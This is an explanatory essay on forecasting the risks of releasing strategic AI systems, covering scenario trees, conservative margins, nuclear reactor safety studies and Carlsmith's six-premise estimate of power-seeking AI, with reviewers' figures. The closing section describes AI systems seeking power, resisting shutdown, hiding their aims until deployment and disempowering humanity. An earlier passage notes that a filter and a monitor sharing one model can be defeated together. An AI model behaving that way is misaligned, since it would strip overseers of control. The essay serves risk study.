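# Forecasting the effects of deploying a strategic AI system: scenario trees, conservative assumptions and sensitivity tests

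## What a deployment forecast is made of

A deployment forecast estimates what will follow when an organisation puts an AI system to use. Developers need these forecasts when they decide whether to release a new model, and regulators have begun to ask for them. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the Code does not define those methods and that specialists have not agreed on them.

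"Deployment" can mean running a system only on the company's own premises, giving it to a limited group of customers, or opening it to everyone. Each gives different people the opportunity to misuse the system, so an estimate for one can be badly wrong for another.

Forecasters often use a scenario tree, a diagram of successive uncertain events or decisions in which each path from start to end is one scenario. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to put in the tree and what to compare it with.

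### Strategic AI systems

A strategic AI system is one whose release changes what major actors, or the system itself, can do to one another, so reactions to the release are part of its effect. This is a working definition, as the phrase has no settled one. For many other AI systems, such as a better dictation program, a forecaster can ignore how rivals and governments will react. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, includes some related terms. A "strategic general-purpose technology" has the potential for vast economic value and a substantial effect on national security, and a "decisive strategic advantage" is a position strong enough for complete world domination. A forecaster usually has a single release to assess, but the first term describes a whole technology and the second an extreme outcome.

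An asset can be important to armies without being strategic. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, gives missiles and machine guns as examples. A state can buy them on world markets or make them with its existing industry, so they do not need attention from the top of government. Connor Wright's summary of the paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) gives the test for a strategic asset as importance times externality times nationalization. An externality is an effect on people outside the transaction, and the nationalization factor falls when that effect spreads readily to other countries. Because the factors multiply, a very important asset with no externalities scores zero.

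States' reactions to an AI system can affect security even when nobody uses the system to attack anyone. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has advanced as far as it otherwise would have in a century. Nuclear submarines deter because they are hard to find. A navy that plans its fleet decades ahead would have to rethink the plan before the last of its new boats had sailed, because those boats might be found.

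"Strategic awareness" is a property of a system's own planning that figures in arguments about AI that seeks power, and a strategic AI system may lack it. For example, a tool that only answers questions about software flaws could upset relations between states without planning anything. A system that understands its own situation well might also just run a warehouse, with no effect on those relations.

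### From a decision to a tree

The analyst starts with a decision and an alternative to compare it with. A one per cent chance of disaster after release counts against release only if another available option has a lower one. The alternative might be withholding the system for a year, releasing it to a few customers, or releasing it with stronger safeguards, and the forecast can differ for each.

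The next parts of the forecast are a starting event and the branches that follow it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that begins with the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes (fraud by means of deceptive messages). The first branch depends on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, the next depends on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, the last depends on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. A tree that works forward from one starting event to its possible outcomes is called an event tree. Nuclear engineers first used event trees on a large scale in the 1970s.

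Each branch then needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of an event given that the earlier events on its path have happened. At the second branch of the phishing tree, this is the probability that defences miss an attack by someone who has already adapted the model for phishing. It is probably higher than the probability that they miss attacks in general.

Each path ends in an outcome, with some measure of how bad it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Probabilistic risk analysis* (2007) defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. In an event tree, the branches show what can go wrong, the conditional probabilities give the likelihood, and the end points record the consequences.

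The analyst also has to fix a time horizon. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, calculates that a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 63 per cent over a hundred years, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe every year is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times. A forecast of "one per cent" therefore has to state the period it covers. The horizon also determines what a branch of the scenario tree means. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the chance that they fail at least once in a year depends on how many attempts are made and whether attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker whose first hundred attempts have failed uses those failures to design the next one, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the risk.

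A tree without probabilities is a set of scenarios rather than a forecast, because it doesn't show how likely events are. A scenario describes a course of events and may leave its likelihood open, as Pruet and colleagues do with the submarines, saying that they avoid predictions about timelines. Convergence Analysis defends using such scenarios for AI because forecasts in the field have a poor record. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that its predictions only narrowly beat chance, although a study of a different set of AI questions found better results. The group recommends that planners combine a few uncertain features of the world, such as three dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe, and ask how a policy would fare in each of the nine combinations.

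One limit of scenario planning is that the number of scenarios grows quickly. Convergence Analysis cites a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 features with a total of 47 possible values yield 15,116,544 scenarios. Another limit is that most policies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners still need probabilities for the scenarios. Convergence Analysis acknowledges this difficulty when it calls scenario planning a complement to forecasting.

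### A worked example: release or withhold

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer can release it now or withhold it for a year. A rival is close to finishing a similar model. The bad outcome is a serious attack within that year, which would be equally severe whichever company's model the attackers used. The numbers in this example are invented.

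| Event, given the events above it | Developer releases | Developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Rival releases a similar model | not in the tree | 0.50 |
| Someone attempts misuse | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Response fails to stop the harm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Serious harm** | **0.006** | **0.009** |

The bottom row comes from multiplying down each column. It may help to picture a thousand repetitions of the year after release. In 300 of them someone attempts misuse, in 30 of those 300 the safeguards fail, and in 6 of those 30 the response fails too. In symbols, with A for the attempt, S for the failure of safeguards and R for the failure of the response,

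P(A and S and R) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(R | A and S) = 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006,

where the upright bar means "given". If the developer withholds, the path has one more step and the rival's safeguards are weaker, which gives 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.009.

Probabilities multiply along a path and add across separate paths. After release, the year can end in four ways: no attempt at misuse (0.70), an attempt that the safeguards stop (0.27), an attempt that gets through and meets an effective response (0.024), and serious harm (0.006). Exactly one of these happens, so their probabilities sum to 1. The chance that misuse gets past the safeguards, whether or not the response works, is the sum of the last two, 0.030.

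The multiplication rule is exact if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose nobody knows how capable the model is. If it is weak, safeguards fail with probability 0.05 and the response fails with probability 0.10. If it is strong, these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.30. If the two cases are equally likely, the average probabilities are 0.10 and 0.20, as in the table. But both failures are more likely when the model is strong, so they tend to occur together. The chance of both, once someone has tried, is the average of 0.005 and 0.045, which is 0.025 instead of 0.020, and the risk of serious harm rises from 0.006 to 0.0075. The table should have used 0.25 for the last step, because a failure of the safeguards is evidence that the model is strong. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume that such quantities are independent, which is rarely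 justified. For example, a system that helps with writing malicious software probably also helps with evading detection. Checking every pair of inputs soon becomes laborious, since five inputs make ten pairs and ten inputs make forty-five.

In the current table, release looks safer, by 0.006 to 0.009. Suppose every entry is a best estimate, the value the analyst considers most accurate, with no safety margin added. How much should the developer rely on the ranking?

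Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how far the conclusion moves. One simple form looks for an input's break-even value, where the recommended decision changes. The two options tie if the developer's own safeguards fail with probability 0.15 instead of 0.10, or if the rival's chance of releasing is one in three instead of one in two. Neither change is large. An analyst would have trouble defending 0.10 against 0.15 for safeguards that nobody has yet tried against determined attackers, so the tree gives release a weak advantage at most.

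### Conservative towards which conclusion

Suppose a cautious reviewer doubles the three probabilities in the release column because they would rather overstate a danger than miss it. The probability of an attempt rises to 0.60, the probability that safeguards fail to 0.20, and the probability that the response fails to 0.40. The product is 0.048, eight times the original. The probability for withholding is still 0.009, so withholding now looks more than five times safer than release.

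A colleague objects that the same doubts apply to the rival's model, and doubles the corresponding three figures in the other column. The product for withholding rises to 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.072, and release is the safer option again. Doubling three factors in both columns multiplies both products by eight, so their order doesn't change. Release had looked riskier only because the figures had been doubled in its column and not in the other.

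The reviewer added conservative assumptions, which are values deliberately set to one side of the best estimate so that any error falls on the side the analyst considers safer. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British nuclear industry guide, describes conservatism as "being on the safe side" and gives the example of setting the radiation dose from an accident higher than the best estimate. The safe side is clear in this case because the engineer wants to know whether the dose stays under a limit, and a design that passes with an exaggerated dose would also pass with the true one.

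A choice between two courses that can both do harm has no safe side to err on. Doubling the figures for release favours withholding, so if release still came out ahead, the developer could trust that result more. Doubling only the figures for the rival's model, which gives 0.006 against 0.072, favours release. An analyst could call either assumption "conservative", so the word is uninformative until the analyst says which conclusion the assumption makes harder to reach.

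Assumptions about rivals are especially easy to misread, because a pessimistic one can favor releasing the developer's own product. Setting a competitor's chance of releasing at 1 raises the risk of withholding from 0.009 to 0.018, which makes release look three times safer by comparison. This may be a good argument for release if the rival really is about to release, but the assumption's apparent caution is no reason to accept it.

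How conservative a forecast should be also depends on its purpose. Jackson and colleagues think that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while lower-bound or merely directional estimates may be enough for deciding which safeguards to improve first. Suppose that, in the example, a regulator forbids any release with more than a one per cent chance of serious harm. The release passes on the best estimates, which put the chance at 0.6 per cent, but fails on the doubled figures, which put it at 4.8 per cent. Doubling both columns therefore changes the regulator's decision, although it could not affect the comparison between the options. A regulator who insists on doubled figures has in effect set a stricter threshold, and could get the same result more openly by keeping the best estimates and lowering the limit to an eighth of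 one per cent.

Adding many safety margins causes problems even when it is clear which direction is safe. The Safety Case Forum calls over-conservatism relatively common, and lists among its symptoms safety cases that are larger and more complex than expected and cost too much to produce. In a scenario tree the margins also multiply. The reviewer who doubled three entries ended with a factor of eight, though each factor of two may have seemed modest.

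### Numbers and structure

All the changes so far have been to numerical assumptions, the values in the table. The table also contains a structural assumption, a choice about which events and links the model includes. The rival appears only in the column for withholding, so the tree assumes that the rival will not release at all if the developer releases first. No entry records this assumption, so doubling or halving the entries could not have revealed it.

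Is it true? A first release might forestall a rival by taking its customers. It might as easily hurry the rival along. Suppose that it makes no difference, and that the rival releases with probability 0.50 in either case. The path through the rival's model, worth 0.009, then belongs in both columns. Release carries the developer's own 0.006 as well, which brings it to about 0.015, against 0.009 for withholding. Withholding now looks safer, although every number in the original table is still there. (The sum is approximate because the two paths are no longer exclusive: both models could lead to an attack in the same year. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 0.01495.)

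The assumption can be expressed as a probability, q, that the rival releases after the developer has done so. A release by the rival leads to serious harm with probability 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.018, so the risk of release is about 0.006 + 0.018q. That is lower than the 0.009 risk of holding back only if q is below one in six. To prefer release on safety grounds, the developer must therefore believe that going first would cut the rival's chance of releasing from 50 per cent to less than about 17. Doubling the three harm probabilities in both columns does not change this break-even value. Studying the rival would do more to settle the dispute than further work on the developer's own misuse figures, despite the time the reviewer spent on them.

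Links of this kind deserve the closest look when the system is strategic, because its effects by definition depend on how others react. They are also easy to leave out. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models represent a snapshot of a likely line of attack against an assumed defence, although in practice defenders adapt and attackers change their methods. They add that modellers choose a model's structure before they estimate any parameter, and find it difficult to revisit later.

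The NRC's guidance on probabilistic risk assessment divides uncertainty about a model into three types: parameter, model and completeness. In the example, doubt about whether safeguards fail 10 or 15 per cent of the time is parameter uncertainty, and doubt about whether release forestalls the rival is model uncertainty. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analyst has left out, which here includes theft. Suppose that thieves have a 10 per cent chance of copying the developer's model during the year, whether or not the developer has released it, and that a stolen copy has no working safeguards. This path adds 0.10 × 0.30 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.006 to both columns, as much as the whole risk of release in the original table. The ranking stays the same, but the risk of release rises from 0.6 to about 1.2 per cent, so the regulator with the one per cent limit would refuse to allow release.

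Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe similarly concluded that many current methods in the field may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk, because any model covers only some of the ways in which things can go wrong. Generous margins on the branches included in a tree might be enough to cover the missing ones, or they might fall far short, and the analyst can't tell which from the tree.

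## Reactor safety studies and the effect of conservative inputs

Nuclear engineers met the problems of missing branches and misplaced margins early. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. No American commercial reactor had had one, so he could not count past cases. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how he proposed instead to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up. The work took three years and became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team wanted a realistic estimate, whereas earlier official studies had deliberately maximised their estimates of an accident's consequences.

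### From a broken pipe to a release of radioactivity

A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. If a large cooling pipe breaks and nothing replaces the lost water, the fuel melts. The study's simplified event tree starts with such a break and branches on whether each of four systems works: the plant's electric power, the emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment building. With two outcomes for each system, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths.

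On one path, the electric power fails, so neither the emergency cooling nor the equipment that removes radioactivity can run, and the core melts. After half a day to a day, the molten mass melts through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor of the containment, and the ground traps most of the radioactivity that escapes. A steam explosion or a build-up of gas could also break the containment above ground, and much more radioactivity could then reach the air.

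The analysts estimated the probability of a power failure with a fault tree, a diagram that traces one bad outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The emergency systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for their controls, so losing either disables them. If each has a failure probability of 0.001, the chance of losing one or the other is about 0.002. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so the analysts multiplied those probabilities instead of adding them. They continued down the tree until they reached pumps, valves and human errors for which they had failure rates. Most of the rates came from other industries, such as fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, and the top of the uncertainty range for a typical rate was 10 or 100 times the bottom.

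Wrongly assuming that the failures on this same path are independent can make its estimated probability far too low. Suppose that power fails after a break with probability 0.002, and that the emergency cooling and the removal equipment each fail with probability 0.01 (the 0.01 is invented). Multiplying the three gives 0.0000002. But the other two systems are certain to fail without power, so the probability that all three fail is 0.002, which is ten thousand times higher. Rasmussen's team built this dependence into the tree, which removed about half of the 16 paths. They also put much of their effort into looking for other single causes that could disable several systems at once, such as one operator handling all of them.

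The team then sorted the possible releases into categories and combined the probability of each with the probabilities of different weather conditions and numbers of people downwind, using weather records and the census. They estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt and about a 1 in 3,000,000 chance per year of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterward, so only about one melt in 150 would be that deadly. They gave these probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

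This realistic study kept some conservative assumptions. The team first analysed many sequences with pessimistic simplifications, set aside those that still contributed little to the risk, and studied the others in more detail. Conservatism does no harm in such screening. The team also treated doubtful cases of partly working equipment as complete failures, and assumed that a core melts either completely or not at all.

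### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the agency to use it more widely. The method had already helped Rasmussen's team trace the largest contribution to core melts in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve. This problem could be addressed without an accurate figure for the total risk, and by the time of the review the reactors concerned had a remedy.

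The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure its uncertainty was greater than the stated factor of five. They declined to offer another figure. The data were limited, and the team had extended its results from two reactors to a hundred without adding uncertainty for differences among the reactors.

The reviewers' harshest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail. In one model the rods fail independently, each with probability 1 in 10,000, so all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². In the other, when one rod fails, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product), which is 10⁻⁹.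 An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, five hundred times as much, and nothing known about control rods favoured one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". But the final error was probably much smaller than five hundredfold. They cite an estimate from operating experience that a failed shutdown was four or five times as likely as the study had calculated.

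Error bounds that are too narrow can distort a forecast even when its central figure is right. Suppose that 1 in 20,000 is the median of a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, and that the factor of five marks the 5th and 95th percentiles. The mean, which determines the expected number of accidents, is then 1.6 times the median. If the factor should have been 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median, or about 1 in 2,400. Wider bounds raise the mean because the high values they add are much further from the median than the low ones.

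Some of the study's defenders accepted part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The NRC announced in response to Lewis that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. The executive summary, which most readers relied on, caused much of the trouble. In *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history, the NRC concedes that the team presented its low probabilities there more confidently than the uncertainty justified.

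### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about six months after the Lewis report, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away as it would through a small break in a pipe. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

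Rasmussen's team had found that the main elements of this accident, which were transients (disturbances that require a shutdown), small losses of coolant and human errors, were important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had pointed this out and complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect it. On this point the tree was a better guide than the regulator's priorities, which still centred on the large pipe break.

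Other parts of the study matched the Three Mile Island accident less well. Neither of the two reactors the team examined in detail was of that plant's design. The tree also had no branch for a core that partly melts and stays inside its vessel, which is what happened. Assuming a complete melt was conservative about the harm, but it meant the study did not analyze how operators might stop a melt that had already begun.

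The accident is also evidence about the estimated rate of core melts. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. The chance of a core melt in that time is 1.5 per cent at the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 7 per cent at the top of the team's range, 1 in 4,000. A single accident can't establish a rate, and events with a 7 per cent chance do happen, but the accident fits better with the wider uncertainty that the reviewers had called for.

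### From prescribed margins to best estimates

Regulators licensed reactors using conservative calculations rather than estimates like Rasmussen's. A 1974 rule required a company to calculate what would happen after a large pipe break and show that emergency cooling would keep the metal cladding around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The rule prescribed many of the inputs. The company had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 per cent of its licensed power, and that the fuel then gave off 1.2 times the decay heat listed in a 1971 industry standard. Together these two margins added about 22 per cent to the decay heat (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). The rule also required pessimistic assumptions about the flow of steam and water. When the government wrote the rule, experiments had not yet shown how well emergency cooling would work.

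In 1988 the NRC amended the rule so that a company could use realistic inputs instead, provided that it estimated the uncertainty in the result and showed a high probability of staying below the same temperature limit. In its guidance, the agency considers 95 per cent high enough. Such a calculation uses the best estimate of decay heat, with a spread of a few per cent, instead of adding a fixed 22 per cent. The NRC said it made the change because research had shown that the prescribed calculations were far more pessimistic than the evidence warranted, and because they restricted how some plants could operate. Companies could still use the old method.

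The amendment also let companies use the newer method to state the safety margin as a probability. A company that follows the prescribed method knows how far it has moved some of the inputs, but not how improbable the resulting temperature is.

### How margins compound

The gap between the two methods grows with the number of uncertain inputs. Suppose a risk is the product of *n* independent lognormal factors, and the logarithm of each has standard deviation σ. A cautious analyst sets every factor at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above the median on the logarithmic scale.

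Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. The *n* margins add up to 1.645*n*σ. The standard deviation of the sum grows more slowly, to σ√*n*, because independent errors partly cancel. The result therefore lies

z = 1.645*n*σ / (σ√*n*) = 1.645√*n*

standard deviations above the middle. For three factors z is 2.85, which is about the 99.8th percentile. For five it is 3.68, about the 99.99th. An analyst who wanted a one-in-twenty chance of being too low has ended with a chance of about one in 8,500.

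The table shows how large the exaggeration is when each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median. This is the narrower of the two typical ranges in the reactor study. The last three columns are multiples of the product's median.

| Factors | Percentile reached | Every factor at its 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the product | Mean of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
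| 3 | 99.8 | 27 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 243 | 11.7 | 3.1 |

With five factors, the cautious figure is about 20 times the true 95th percentile and 80 times the mean. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this overstatement by running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions, which gives the distribution of the product. Rasmussen's team used it to combine the uncertainties in component failure rates.

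This result depends on the factors being independent. If they rise and fall together perfectly, setting each at its 95th percentile puts the product at its own 95th percentile, so the conservatism doesn't compound. With five factors and a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, the product lies at about the 98th percentile. An analyst who doesn't know the correlations therefore can't tell how conservative the answer is.

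### Misordered risks

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), applied this kind of arithmetic to the regulation of chemicals. If an estimate multiplies five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency built its cancer estimates from many conservative choices. For example, it often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and it used data from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

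Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that assessors exaggerate some risks more than others. Equal exaggeration would leave the ranking of the risks unchanged, as it did in the choice between releasing and withholding a model. But suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides and a regulator bans B, farmers will switch to A and more people will get cancer. The distortion works against new products in particular, because assessors have to guess how people will use them and tend to guess high, while often nobody assesses the older products they would replace.

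They propose using the expected value, the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. If scientists think there is a 90 per cent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 2 in 100,000. A conservative assessor would report 1 in 10,000, about five times as much. They argue that a society that especially dreads cancer can spend more on preventing it without first exaggerating how common it is.

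There is some evidence that the official figures were too high. According to *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* in *Resources*, every re-evaluation proposed by the time it was written, including those of arsenic and dioxin, had lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of ten. However, these re-evaluations did not count actual cancers.

Defenders of conservatism reply that an expected value covers only what the model contains. Lewis and colleagues took a similar position when they reviewed the work of Rasmussen's team. They accepted that the team should aim for realism, but held that "the usual conservatisms must be incorporated" when a regulator makes decisions. They also thought that no event tree or fault tree could be mathematically complete. Some of them believed that unlisted accident sequences would raise the risk of a core melt by a small factor at most.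 Frank von Hippel, also a reviewer, doubted that anyone could establish this for such a complex machine.

Unforeseen failures are a good reason to build margins into a plant, but a weaker reason to add them to a calculation. The containment at Three Mile Island protected people from a sequence of failures that its designers did not have to foresee. An inflated failure rate helps only if it leads someone to build or do something that also protects against dangers missing from the analysis. The size of the total margin also does not depend on how much the analyst left out. A model with conservative values for five uncertain inputs has a larger total margin than a model with two, even if the second model omits more. An analyst who suspects a missing path would do better to keep the best estimates and state separately how much risk that path would have to add to change the decision.

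### What carries over to AI

A large release of radioactivity from a reactor is possible only if the fuel melts, so Rasmussen's team could work backward from that one event and screen thousands of paths to it. Analysts of AI have no comparable event. Serious harm might come from fraud, attacks on software, the system's own conduct or a route that nobody has yet described, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. The reactor study also left deliberate human acts out of its risk estimate, whereas present AI risk models often deal almost entirely with such acts.

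Failure data are also harder to obtain for AI safeguards than for reactor parts. A pump in a chemical plant is similar enough to a pump in a reactor for its failure record to be useful. The safeguards on an AI model may be in use for only a few months before the developer replaces the model, and attackers adapt their methods to find weaknesses, which has no equivalent in ordinary pump failures. The later branches depend on how governments and rival companies respond, and analysts have no data on those responses comparable to the weather records and census figures that the reactor analysts could use.

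Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts with inadequate data still use the trees to find out how accidents could unfold. These analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and not feel pressed to put a number, other than a bound, on what they can't quantify. An AI developer could use a tree in this way to check whether two safeguards share a cause of failure, even without knowing how often either one fails. If a filter on users' requests and a monitor of the system's answers rely on the same underlying model, one trick might defeat both, just as one power failure disables both the emergency cooling and the equipment that removes radioactivity.

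## Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI

An analyst can also examine each step in one way that AI might do serious harm. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers a scenario in which people build AI systems that can plan, lose control of them, and permanently lose power to them. He divides the scenario into six premises and multiplies their probabilities, which gives about a 5 per cent chance that it happens by 2070. Twelve reviewers and a panel of 21 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, later gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

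### From feasible systems to disempowerment

The tree is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It has agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model represents reasonably well the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

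Strategic awareness comes in degrees. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Strategic awareness matters because of an argument known as instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans and understands power has a reason to seek it even if nobody gave it that aim.

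| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
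| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The incentives premise holds even if planning and strategic awareness are only by-products of the most efficient training methods. In Carlsmith's sense of "incentive", people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if flammable wood is the cheapest material. He assigns a 20 per cent probability to worlds in which collections of specialised systems do the work without planning or strategic awareness.

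Carlsmith is least sure about how difficult alignment is. He expects trouble because developers select systems by how they behave and do not directly control what objectives the systems end up with. But ordinary testing may expose many of the problems, and a system can hide its aims until release only if it cares about being released and escapes detection. A bad system could also look attractive to deploy because it makes money, its developers overrate their ability to control it, or a less careful competitor is about to deploy one.

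A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith doubts that damage will reach that level, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people some warning. He also thinks that much damage would still fall far short of everyone losing control, so he puts the probability of disempowerment at only 40 per cent. He admits he has thought little about the last premise.

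The other 95 per cent of the probability is divided according to which premise fails first. There is a 35 per cent chance that APS systems never become feasible, a 13 per cent chance that they do but nobody has a strong incentive to build them, and a 31 per cent chance that alignment turns out not to be so much harder. In about 7 per cent of cases no failure does more than a trillion dollars of damage, and in about 8 per cent one does but humanity keeps or regains control. On these numbers, if a failure that costly happens, people are more likely to contain it than not.

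The premises about alignment and failures cover every APS system that anyone deploys before 2070, and Carlsmith says that he is not comparing ways to reduce the risk. A single developer can't use the 5 per cent estimate to decide whether to release a model, because the tree doesn't start from that decision and gives no separate estimate of the risk if the developer withholds it. To make that estimate, the developer would have to say which premises the release changes, for example by putting pressure on less careful rivals or by giving early warning of a problem.

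### The reviewers' numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to criticise a draft and assign their own probabilities to the premises. Carlsmith published their answers. In the table below, the "Product" column shows each reviewer's probabilities multiplied together, and the last column shows the overall probability the reviewer gave.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
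|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (unclear) | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (unclear) | none | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
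| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | merged | 95% | merged | merged | 95% (merged) | 77% | >77% |

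The median total is just under 3 per cent, not far from Carlsmith's, but the totals range from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers, so neither the median nor the range is strong evidence of what experts in general believe.

Reviewers who disagree about the premises can also reach similar totals. David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrive at 2 per cent. Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely by 2070 (10 per cent) but almost sure to cause huge damage if the earlier premises hold (95 per cent). The anonymous reviewer gives nearly the reverse, 90 and 10 per cent. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow and both reviewers kept their other estimates, Wallace's estimate of the risk would be about 17 per cent and the anonymous reviewer's about 2.5 per cent.

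Some of the spread in the reviewers' estimates may come from differences in how they read the premises. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for rough probabilities on claims it described as imprecisely defined. David Thorstad and Eli Lifland both wanted a clearer account of strategic awareness, and two of the second anonymous reviewer's answers are hard to interpret.

### Changing one premise at a time

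A simple test sets one premise to the lowest and then the highest value that the reviewers gave it, and keeps the other five at Carlsmith's values. The results below exclude Soares, who merged premises, and the second anonymous reviewer. The last column also excludes Thorstad.

| Premise changed | Reviewers' range | Risk of catastrophe | Risk without Thorstad's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% | 0.8–7.1% |
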